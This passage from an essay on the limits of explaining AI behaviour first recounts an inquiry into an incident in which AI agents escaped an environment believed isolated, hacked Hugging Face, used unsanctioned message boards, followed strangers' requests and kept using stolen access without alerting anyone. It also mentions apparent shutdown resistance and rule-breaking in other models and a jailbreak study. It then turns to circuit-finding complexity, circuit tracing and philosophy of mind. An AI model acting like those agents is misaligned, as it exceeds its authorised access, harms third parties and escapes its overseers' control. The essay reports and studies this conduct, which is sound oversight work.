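The day before the scope was settled, METR had published a proposal for what outsiders should investigate after an incident like this. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resemble questions in the proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about ExploitGym. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

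This inquiry therefore did not investigate the training history, although there were leads. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers on a message board. OpenAI had also said in a conference talk that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. A commentary, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, concludes that this created a feedback loop of misaligned behaviour. That could well be right, because if agents that got help from a board earned higher rewards, training would have strengthened the habit of using one. To show this, someone would have to compare the rewards with and without that help, as OpenAI did for the goblins.

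Outsiders cannot make that comparison because OpenAI holds the training records. OpenAI also cut some details of HPIM's training from the published report, citing intellectual property. For the public, the training history is therefore withheld as well as uninvestigated, though it is clear what is missing, who has it and why it matters. OpenAI's own staff may have got further, since their investigation was still running when the visitors were there.

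The Decoder reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents show that the behaviour recurs, but not that it has the same cause each time. Experts interviewed by Scientific American disagree about how significant this is. One says that people asked a system to hack and it hacked. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research organisation Apollo Research, replies in effect that agents kept choosing routes that nobody had authorised. The request to hack explains why the agents hacked at all, so the only puzzle is the one Hobbhahn raises, which is why they hacked Hugging Face rather than the assigned program.

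A full count of similar incidents would require records that companies keep private. A senator's letter to OpenAI, published by Capitol Releases (2026), asks the company to list every incident in which its agents escaped containment and to say whether it restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Until OpenAI or someone else with the records provides such a list, part of the answer is withheld.

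The transcripts contain only hints of how far the agents would have gone. One agent declined to join the attack. Another kept using stolen access but avoided commands that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to a dataset, because it considered this manipulation. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

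These observations cover only one situation. Finding out what the agents would do in another requires putting them in it, and the inquiry did not include such experiments. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol as much as they liked, so the obstacle was scope and time, not access. Experiments on it would not have matched the original test exactly, because OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for that test. For HPIM, access was also an obstacle.

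### The model that nobody could run

The investigators could not send requests to HPIM, the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. In July, the company had said that it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted it from research access. The reason was apparently containment, which is a serious reason because copies of the model had just got out of an environment that OpenAI believed to be isolated.

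Critics replied that they saw no good reason to keep the company's own researchers away from the model permanently. They have a point, because OpenAI's statement explains why it shut the model down in July but not why a later test, on machines with no outside connection, would be too dangerous. Encrypting the model also preserved it, so the answers to questions that depend on rerunning HPIM are withheld rather than lost, and OpenAI could still allow the reruns.

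OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a high-level account of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

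Some critics think an inquiry on these terms cannot be independent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, observe that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. Knowing that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

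The objection seems stronger against the choice of questions than against the answers. OpenAI supplied more data each time the investigators found a gap, and the resulting account is hardly flattering. But the agreement covered the design of the benchmark, which other people had built, and excluded OpenAI's training. The exclusion may not have been a deliberate attempt to shift attention, since training is much harder to investigate in six days. Even so, readers learn a lot about the test's flaws and very little about those of the models.

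### Investigating the root cause

METR's proposal sets out how to fill these gaps. According to The Decoder's summary, outside researchers would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

Investigators who ran the models again could change one condition at a time. They could give HPIM the same impossible task with and without a message board, or add a sentence saying that "this task cannot be done" is an acceptable answer. If the cheating stopped, the cause would be partly how the model understood its instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives reasons to expect surprises from such tests. In one case it describes, a model appeared to resist being shut down while working on maths problems. A closer look suggested that the model had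 conflicting instructions about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and the resistance disappeared when researchers told it which took priority. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and broke that rule after the tool stopped working. This looked like deliberate deception, but the model stopped doing it once the instructions covered what to do if the tool broke.

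Investigators would search the training data with classifiers, here language models that read each training episode and answer a set question about it, such as whether the agent used an unauthorised route. They could then count such episodes and see whether those episodes earned higher rewards than honest attempts at the same task. Interviews would help them choose the questions, as the remark about training agents to collaborate shows.

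Even a strong association would not prove that these episodes caused the attack. To test causation, METR suggests ablations, in which investigators remove part of the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. If a model trained without the suspect episodes still attacked outside systems when its task was impossible, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. This is the most informative test on the list and probably the most expensive, though investigators might reduce the expense by repeating only a late stage of training or using a smaller model.

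More time and access do not guarantee that the public learns more. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR later spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, separately from its probe of the hacking incidents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

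METR adds that even those who saw the removed evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. So the size of the speed-up is partly an open question for METR and Anthropic, while the evidence needed to study it is withheld from everyone else. METR was able to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, however. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing from their text, although it had the right to veto the whole review. But they worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, so Anthropic had much less to redact.

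### An undetermined cause

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify after serious AI incidents, and they compare the Hugging Face attack with a plane crash. US air-accident investigators already have such powers, and sometimes report that they could not find the cause.

On March 3, 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled over and dived into the ground as it approached Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 21 months and reported in December 1992 that it could not identify conclusive evidence to explain the crash.

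The NTSB's conclusion was justified. Its investigators had the wreckage and could demand records from the airline and the manufacturer. They examined the aircraft's controls, studied the weather, and narrowed the possible causes to a fault in the controls or a rotor, a violent roll of air that can form when strong winds cross mountains. They also explained why they could not choose between the two. They had found defects in the rudder system, but the pilots could easily have countered any of them. The conditions favoured a rotor, but too little was known about rotors to say whether one could have caused the crash. The flight recorder was an old type that stored only five kinds of measurement, and rudder position was not one of them.

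The question was therefore open in the strict sense. No rudder data existed to withhold, and the report identified the two explanations for other engineers to test.

Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people. In 1996 the crew of a third had similar trouble but landed safely and could describe it. Tests then showed that the valve controlling the rudder could jam and move the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. In 2001 the NTSB revised its report to give this as the most likely cause of the crash of Flight 585.

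Investigators solved the case by comparing similar incidents and testing the suspect part under different conditions. At OpenAI, the agreement excluded looking for a wider pattern, and the restriction on HPIM prevented anyone from testing the model that did most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues never claimed that the root cause was undetermined, and they would not have been justified in doing so, because they had not been allowed to look for it.

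## Intractable: limits on explanation that can be proved or measured

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have learned more with extra time, the training records and a working copy of HPIM. None of these would help with an intractable question, whose answer would take too much computation to find or is too long for a person to grasp. Several results in mathematics and computer science seem to show that explaining neural networks is intractable in this sense. The proofs are sound, but their assumptions about what an explanation must do and which networks it must cover often fail for the behaviour that someone wants explained.

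### Tables with no pattern

Suppose someone labels each of 1,000 photographs "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, then trains a network until it gives the assigned label for every photograph. A full account of the network's answers has to contain these labels in some form.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of 1,000 yes/no labels. A description of a table is also a string of bits, and the number of strings shorter than 980 bits is 2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2⁹⁷⁹ = 2⁹⁸⁰ − 1. Each string describes at most one table. The share of tables with a description shorter than 980 bits is therefore below 2⁹⁸⁰/2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, which is fewer than one in a million. The descriptions can be in any language, including computer code, provided that people agree on it before they toss the coins. (Otherwise they could simply let "X" stand for the table they got.)

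Most tables have no short description, even if the description is allowed to get some labels wrong. Fewer than 2⁴⁶⁹ tables agree with a given table on at least 900 of the 1,000 labels. By the same counting, fewer than one table in a million has a description shorter than 511 bits that gets at least 90% of the labels right.

So an explanation by mechanism that reproduces the answers will almost certainly be about as long as the table. But "it memorised these labels" is still a good explanation by training history. From it we can predict that the network will do no better than chance on new photographs, and that it would give the opposite answer for photograph 17 if someone reversed that label and trained it again. It also explains why the network answers "yes" rather than "no" for photograph 17. The coin came up heads and training made the network reproduce that result, so there is no further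 fact about the photograph to find.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string has close to the maximum complexity for its length, but according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, we can describe everything important about it by saying that it is random. *Sophistication* measures only the structured part of a string. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. For the coin tosses, this set is "all tables of 1,000 labels", which takes a few words to specify. Random labels are therefore a poor model of a deep mystery, because they contain almost nothing to understand. A behaviour that resisted explanation would need a lot of structure as well as a long description.

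A short description can also be useless as an explanation. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle regenerate all its weights. Someone who read the program would know how AlphaZero was produced, but would have to repeat the training to find out which move it prefers, and even then would not know why it prefers that move.

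The counting argument assumes that the labels are random, so it does not apply to much of what a language model does. A model that had only stored its training text could not complete sentences that nobody had written before. But models also memorise facts that follow no short rule, such as phone numbers and birthdays, and for these the place to look for an explanation is usually the training history.

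It is much harder to show that a particular behaviour is incompressible. The first 1,000 binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program produces them. No general procedure can find the shortest description of every string. The networks that learned modular multiplication also seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies, until somebody analysed them in terms of exponents. Even a proof of incompressibility wouldn't always make a question intractable, because 1,000 bits fit into 125 characters of ordinary text, which a person could memorise.

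### The search for the smallest circuit

Researchers who want to explain a behaviour by its mechanism often look for a circuit small enough to study. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how much computation such searches require in plain layered networks.

One task is to find a *sufficient circuit*, a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output on a given input when all the other neurons are off. The searcher must find one within a size limit or report that none exists. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one can be very hard, because a network with only 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) sets of neurons. A computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

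Adolfi and colleagues proved that the task is *NP-complete*. A method that was fast for every network, meaning that its running time grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems despite decades of work. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, even one that avoids trying every set.

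The proofs also show that the task remains hard even if the network is shallow, the circuit can be somewhat larger than the smallest one, or the method can occasionally give a wrong answer. It is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then involves searching through the inputs. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also hard.

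These proofs concern the worst case. They show that any fast method will fail on some networks, but not which ones, or whether a particular company's chat model is among them. Computers routinely solve large practical examples of other NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Adolfi and colleagues show that the single-input version of circuit finding can be converted into this problem, and suggest using the methods developed for it.

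The paper uses worst-case analysis because people know little about the structure of trained networks. It acknowledges that this structure might make the search easier, but says the experimental evidence so far points the other way. That evidence is largely that existing methods give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. It is much weaker than the proofs, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

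A tractable alternative to finding the smallest circuit is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot do without. A simple method is to switch off the neurons one after another and stop just before the output changes. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 runs. The resulting circuit may include many unnecessary neurons, but it works, and removing the last neuron tested breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues think one well-known automated method produces interesting circuits because it solves roughly this easier task. They conclude that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

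The easier task might well be enough for the company whose model refused to discuss a kitchen knife. If its engineers find activity that the refusal depends on, they will have learned something whether or not a smaller circuit exists.

Deliberate scrambling would be a more serious obstacle. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing them would in the worst case be hopeless. The centre proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. So a mechanism could be intractable for someone who has only the finished weights but much easier to explain for someone who saw how they developed. A company that calls such a question intractable should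 therefore say whether it kept intermediate versions of the model and whether anybody examined them.

### Rice's theorem and irreducible processes

People sometimes appeal to an even more general result, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property.

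No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "knife". Suppose one could. We could take any program, suppress its output, and add an instruction at the end to print "knife". The modified program would print "knife" if and only if the original finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

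Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory. But one pass through a neural network always ends after a fixed number of steps, and the network accepts only a finite number of inputs, so in principle we could check them all. The clock with 113 hours has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, which a computer can test almost immediately. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to ever test.

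Rice's theorem rules out a method that settles such a question for every program, but engineers can often settle it for a particular program. For example, if they fix the probability of the token "knife" at zero after the last layer, they can prove without testing any prompts that the model will never output this token.

An agent that writes files and runs for weeks is closer to the programs Rice had in mind, although its memory is still finite. However, questions about an incident usually concern a run that has already ended. Why an agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 depends on what happened in a finite number of recorded steps, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

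The physicist Stephen Wolfram is known for a related idea, *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if there is no faster way to find its result than to go through the steps. His standard example, Rule 30, starts with a single black cell in an endless row of white ones. In each new row, a cell is black if exactly one of two conditions held in the previous row: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The colours in the middle of the resulting pattern look random, and there is no known shortcut for predicting them.

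Yet we can say a good deal about Rule 30 without running it. A white cell just outside the pattern has one black neighbour, so it always turns black. The pattern therefore grows by one cell on each side at every step. After a million steps it will be 2,000,001 cells wide, with a black cell at each end.

Conversations between AI models may be similar. Letting two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk may be the only way to find out exactly what they will say, but nearly all of their open-ended conversations soon turned to consciousness. Irreducibility would not prevent anyone from explaining that tendency. It also limits only what can be predicted without running the process, and people who have a model's weights can rerun it as often as they like, changing one word or one feature at a time.

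### Several explanations for one network

A network might have too many usable explanations rather than none. Statisticians call this problem *non-identifiability*. Several explanations fit the available evidence equally well, and more evidence of the same kind will not decide between them.

We can see this in a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one is 1. It has four units, each of which turns a negative total into zero. The network answers "yes" when the final sum is greater than 0.5.

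| a, b | P: a − b | Q: b − a | R: a + b | S: a + b − 1 | P + Q + R − 2S | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

There are 16 ways to keep some of the units and switch off the rest. Six of them give the right answer for all four inputs, and the two smallest have no units in common. One keeps P, which detects a without b, and Q, which detects b without a. The other keeps R, which counts the inputs that are 1, and S, which cancels the count when both are 1. The two pairs use different algorithms, and a researcher who found one pair and stopped there might conclude that the other pair does nothing.

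The full network gives the same answers if we switch off P and Q, or if we switch off R and S instead. But if we switch off P and R together, it gets the input 1, 0 wrong. The network runs both methods at once, and either one is enough on its own. The two researchers disagreed because each was looking for the smallest set of units that gives the right answers, and there are two such sets. Describing the whole network resolves the disagreement.

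This is easy with four units and much harder with millions. Adolfi and colleagues proved that even counting the sufficient circuits in a network is intractable in general. Parallel methods also seem common in language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found them for almost every prompt they examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path led from features for Jordan to "basketball", and another from the word "sport" to sports in general.

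Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. We can describe R and S as counting the inputs, or as checking that at least one is 1 but not both, and the choice matters little if both descriptions lead us to expect the same results from every experiment. Where they lead to different expectations, we can run the experiment. Non-identifiability therefore justifies saying that a circuit which matches the behaviour may not be the one responsible for it, but not that the behaviour has no explanation.

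### Coincidences that ought to have a reason

All these results leave open the possibility that a network does something remarkable for no reason that anybody could state. The Alignment Research Center is working on the hypothesis that this does not happen. It starts from the principle, proposed by the mathematician and Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

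The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about sequences of logic gates. Each sequence maps 3n input bits to 3n output bits and is reversible, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, a little over a million. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of finding none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A sequence of gates that produces none must surely have some special structure. For example, a sequence that flips every bit obviously produces none, because it turns the last ten zeros into ones.

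According to the conjecture, such a reason always exists and can be checked. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that takes the list of gates and a piece of advice whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the list. The program accepts every sequence that has the coincidence if it is given the right advice, but it rejects 99% of random sequences whatever the advice.

If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to *NP = coNP*, which means, roughly, that whenever a search of this kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt this. The 99% version lets the checker wrongly accept some sequences, so the advice has to be good evidence but need not be a proof.

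Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because there may be no way to rule out a sequence that has the property by chance. If the conjecture were refuted, the centre might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

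*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting any of those versions would refute the original. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a way to test the idea on neural networks instead of logic gates. To call a network's behaviour an outrageous coincidence, we need to know what a random network would do. They proved that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if the function inside each unit is nonlinear and averages zero for inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The common function that turns negative totals into zero does not meet the second condition because its average is positive, but subtracting a suitable constant corrects this.

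The conjecture does not imply that every oddity has a reason. As Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center points out, ten bits are enough to pick out one of about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen without any special reason. Likewise, if chatbot users look for a thousand kinds of strange behaviour and report the ten they find, some of those ten may have no interesting cause.

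The conjecture is also compatible with the table of random labels. It would be an outrageous coincidence if an untrained network happened to match all 1,000 coin tosses, so a network that does so must have a reason. The reason is that its weights store the table. A checker could verify this, but the advice might be as long as the table itself. The existence of a checkable reason therefore doesn't guarantee one that is short enough for a person to grasp. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, and does not look for explanations that humans can understand. It wants explanations that a computer can use, for instance to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, because it does not consider it safe to assume that people will understand the structures that matter. (Whether a network could depend on concepts that no human could learn is a question for a later section.)

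Progress has been uneven. *Competing with sampling* describes the Alignment Research Center's shift in 2025 to a more concrete goal, estimating a network's typical output from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. The researchers now have a method that does this for plain layered networks, but the result is an average over random weights, and a trained network's weights are far from random. For trained networks, researchers must identify the structure that training has added. The centre acknowledges in a more recent account that there is not "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and says that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. Its executive director, who announced a return to the post in *Returning to ARC*, still calls the programme an ambitious bet.

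### How much circuit tracing explains

Measurements on real models may also provide evidence of intractability. The best-known figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who reported in March 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Their method, *circuit tracing*, starts by training a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute has 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than the original neurons. For a given prompt, software graphs the active features and how they influence each other, then removes those features that contribute little. Researchers then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test their account on the original model.

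For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the account well, because a model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas should not have reacted this way. The graph also contained a shortcut that ran alongside the two steps.

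The figure of a quarter is rough. The researchers say it is difficult to quantify, and they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. Nor does it mean they understood a quarter of the model, since even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They write that a faithful description would apparently require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" even in relatively simple contexts. If that holds for every way of describing the model, complete mechanistic explanations are intractable for people. But most questions don't require a complete explanation. The Texas features explain why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", even though the graph leaves out most of the mechanism.

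Some of the failures on the other three quarters of the prompts came from a known gap in the method, so they don't show that those prompts are inexplicable. Language models have *attention* layers, which move information from one word to another. The original graphs recorded what moved but not why the model had selected it. For example, the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, and the graph showed only that this "B" came from the "B" in the question.

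Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled much of this gap four months later with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They found that some attention components attend to features that mark an answer as correct, which explains why the model picked B rather than A or C. They tested this by suppressing these features on the right answer and adding them to a wrong one. They say that the missing information had made the earlier graphs useless for many prompts, but they do not report what share of prompts the improved method explains. No comparable figure for 2026 seems to have been published either.

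The existing 2026 results measure how well software can annotate attribution graphs, not how often circuit tracing succeeds. Until recently, people had to group and interpret the features by hand, which took a trained researcher one or two hours per prompt when it went well. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the job to a language model. On prompts like the one about Dallas, it identified a group of features for the middle step in 97 of 100 cases. This figure isn't comparable with the 25% for circuit tracing, because the task was simple and the test was whether the software could find a middle step that was already known. More relevantly, they also had the software annotate 1,000 graphs for prompts from Wikipedia and flag the interesting ones for human review. With that many graphs, researchers could estimate a success rate for ordinary text instead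 of for hand-picked prompts.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the description of the graphs as well. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, the system found groups of features responsible for a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice despite its training. The researchers could steer the model with these groups.

Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that the graphs still contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts. But a short summary of a graph might predict accurately what happens when someone changes the model, so size alone doesn't make the behaviour intractable. Automatic methods for producing such summaries are still new.

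## Arguments from philosophy of mind that some things cannot be explained

A question with a short, simple answer could still be closed if people lacked the concepts to understand that answer. Those who argue that closed questions exist have mostly been concerned with how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience. An experience is conscious, in this sense, if it feels like something to have it, as it does to have a toothache or taste sugar.

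### Ignoramus and ignorabimus

In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, an 1872 lecture to German scientists and physicians, the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond distinguished two ways of admitting ignorance. He said that scientists who cannot yet explain a physical process say *ignoramus* ("we do not know") and can hope to find out later. He thought they had to say *ignorabimus* ("we shall not know") about the ultimate nature of matter and force, and he argued that consciousness marks a second permanent limit.

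His argument starts from the most complete knowledge of a brain that he could imagine. A scientist would know the position and motion of every atom in it, and could calculate where each would be at any time, as astronomers do with planets. The same knowledge of a muscle would fully explain how it contracts. In the brain, it would reveal which movements of atoms accompany the sound of an organ or the smell of a rose. But motion can only produce more motion or turn into stored energy, and the total energy stays the same. Physical causes therefore account for all the physical effects, and no step in the scientist's calculation produces a feeling. The scientist could fully understand a person in dreamless sleep, but no longer could once the person began to dream, however faintly.

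Du Bois-Reymond believed that anyone who arranged the right atoms in the right way would recreate Julius Caesar at the Rubicon, with his memories and ambitions, so he wasn't arguing for an immaterial soul. He thought that whoever did this would still not understand why the atoms produced a mind.

Du Bois-Reymond thought this limit followed from what a scientific explanation is, not from any weakness of the human brain, so he applied it even to an imaginary intelligence that knew everything about every atom in the universe. Some contemporaries, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, objected that he had defined science too narrowly, as the mechanics of atoms, and that later discoveries might remove the limit. Physicists did later give up the idea that everything consists of atoms moved by central forces, but this affects his argument only if the newer theories differ from mechanics in a way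 that matters to it.

The best-known reply came from the mathematician David Hilbert, who said at a congress in Paris in 1900 that "in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*". He meant that mathematicians can settle every definite problem, either by solving it or by proving that it can't be solved in the way intended.

One such proof shows that the ancient problem of squaring the circle cannot be solved. The task is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. If the circle has a radius of 1, the square needs sides of length √π. Every length that these tools can produce from a length of 1 comes from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. All such lengths are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any equation of this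 kind, so √π isn't either. His proof established that the task is impossible, which more than two thousand years of failed attempts had not done.

In 1930 Hilbert extended his claim to natural science in a speech to the society where du Bois-Reymond had introduced the slogan *ignorabimus*. Smith, in *David Hilbert's Radio Address* (2014), suggests that Hilbert probably chose this audience for that reason. A short radio version of the speech ended with "We must know, we will know". The day before the speech, in the same city, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem. It shows that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure can check its proofs, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. As Smith notes, this ruled out Hilbert's plan for the foundations of mathematics. But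 a statement that one set of axioms leaves undecided may follow from a stronger set, so the theorem did not identify a truth that nobody could ever know.

Hilbert never showed that natural science has no *ignorabimus* (a question it can never answer), so he did not refute du Bois-Reymond. In 1900 he had admitted that nobody had proved even the claim that mathematics has none, and he called it a conviction. Researchers would still do well to share his confidence, much as they would to follow Charles Peirce's rule against blocking the way of inquiry.

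### Problems and mysteries

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *problems*, which people can tackle with ideas they more or less understand, from *mysteries*, which remain as obscure as when people first raised them. One of his examples of a mystery is how people choose what to say or do. He admitted that the division was partly his own judgement of what inquiry had achieved, so it separates questions on which people have made progress from those on which they have not. In later work he used "mystery" in a much stronger sense, for a question that human minds cannot answer even in principle.

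Chomsky expects mysteries because, he argues, abilities and limits have the same source. A child can learn a language from patchy evidence, he says, because the child's mind is built to consider only certain kinds of grammar. The same restriction would prevent the child from learning a very different kind of language. Similarly, a rat can learn to run many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. If humans are biological organisms too, there should also be things that they are unable to grasp.

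The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar claim about minds in general. His *Modularity of Mind* (1983) uses the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that a mind's own make-up limits which problems it can solve. He thought that nearly every serious theory of the mind implies such a limit. For example, if people build all their ideas from sensations, as some theories hold, then nobody can think of anything that sensations do not supply.

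*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) distinguishes Fodor's case, in which a mind lacks the concepts to express a hypothesis, from limits on how a mind combines concepts, which hypotheses occur to it, and what physical resources it has. Only a lack of concepts that nobody could remedy would be closure in the sense used here. A limit on memory would not count, for example, because a person who cannot hold a hundred numbers in mind can write them down.

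The same work also separates the limits of individuals from those of societies. Critics of Fodor have pointed out that people often acquire a concept by relying on experts or instruments. Most people who can think about quarks rely on physicists in this way. They did not form the concept from their own experience, and could not say exactly what a quark is.

Chomsky and Fodor make it plausible that human understanding has limits, but their arguments do not show which questions humans are unable to answer. A rat gives no sign of being puzzled by prime numbers, and people may be equally unaware of the questions they cannot answer. To show that a particular question is beyond human understanding, someone has to say what its answer requires and why human minds cannot supply it.

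### McGinn's argument

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn tried to show that humans cannot explain consciousness. He calls a type of mind closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. The property may still be real, and a different type of mind might understand it easily. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp what an electron is, but this doesn't make electrons mysterious in themselves.

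In outline, his argument is as follows.

1. The brain has some natural property, P, that explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People cannot discover P by introspection, that is, by attending to their own experiences.
3. They cannot discover P by perceiving the brain.
4. They cannot reach the concept of P by inference from what they perceive.
5. They have no other way to form the concept, so human minds are closed to P.

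McGinn states the first four steps openly and relies on the fifth.

The definition is fairly uncontroversial, but Daniel Dennett rejected the comparison with monkeys. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he pointed out that monkeys are never baffled by questions about electrons, because they do not understand the questions. Humans have language, which lets them ask about consciousness and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett argued that some possible book in plain English must contain the best short statement of how consciousness works. He asked why a person who could understand each of its sentences should be unable to understand the book.

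McGinn's paper already replies to the point about questions, arguing that a mind can ask a question whose answer it cannot understand. He imagines a "Humean mind", after the philosopher David Hume, that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Such a mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container pushes harder on the walls when it gets hotter, and could wonder why. But it could never find the answer, because it could not form the concept of a molecule too small to perceive.

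Being able to parse a sentence is not enough to understand it, since a five-year-old might read a book on relativity aloud without understanding it. But the child can grow up and learn the missing concepts one at a time from people who have them. Monkeys cannot do this, which makes them poor evidence about human limits. Dennett's reply therefore weakens the comparison with monkeys, but it does not prove that language can express every concept or that people could learn them all.

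### Looking inward and looking at the brain

McGinn's claim about introspection is the easiest to accept. Someone with a toothache knows how it feels but cannot tell from the feeling that it depends on a brain, let alone how, and people had toothaches long before anyone knew what brains do.

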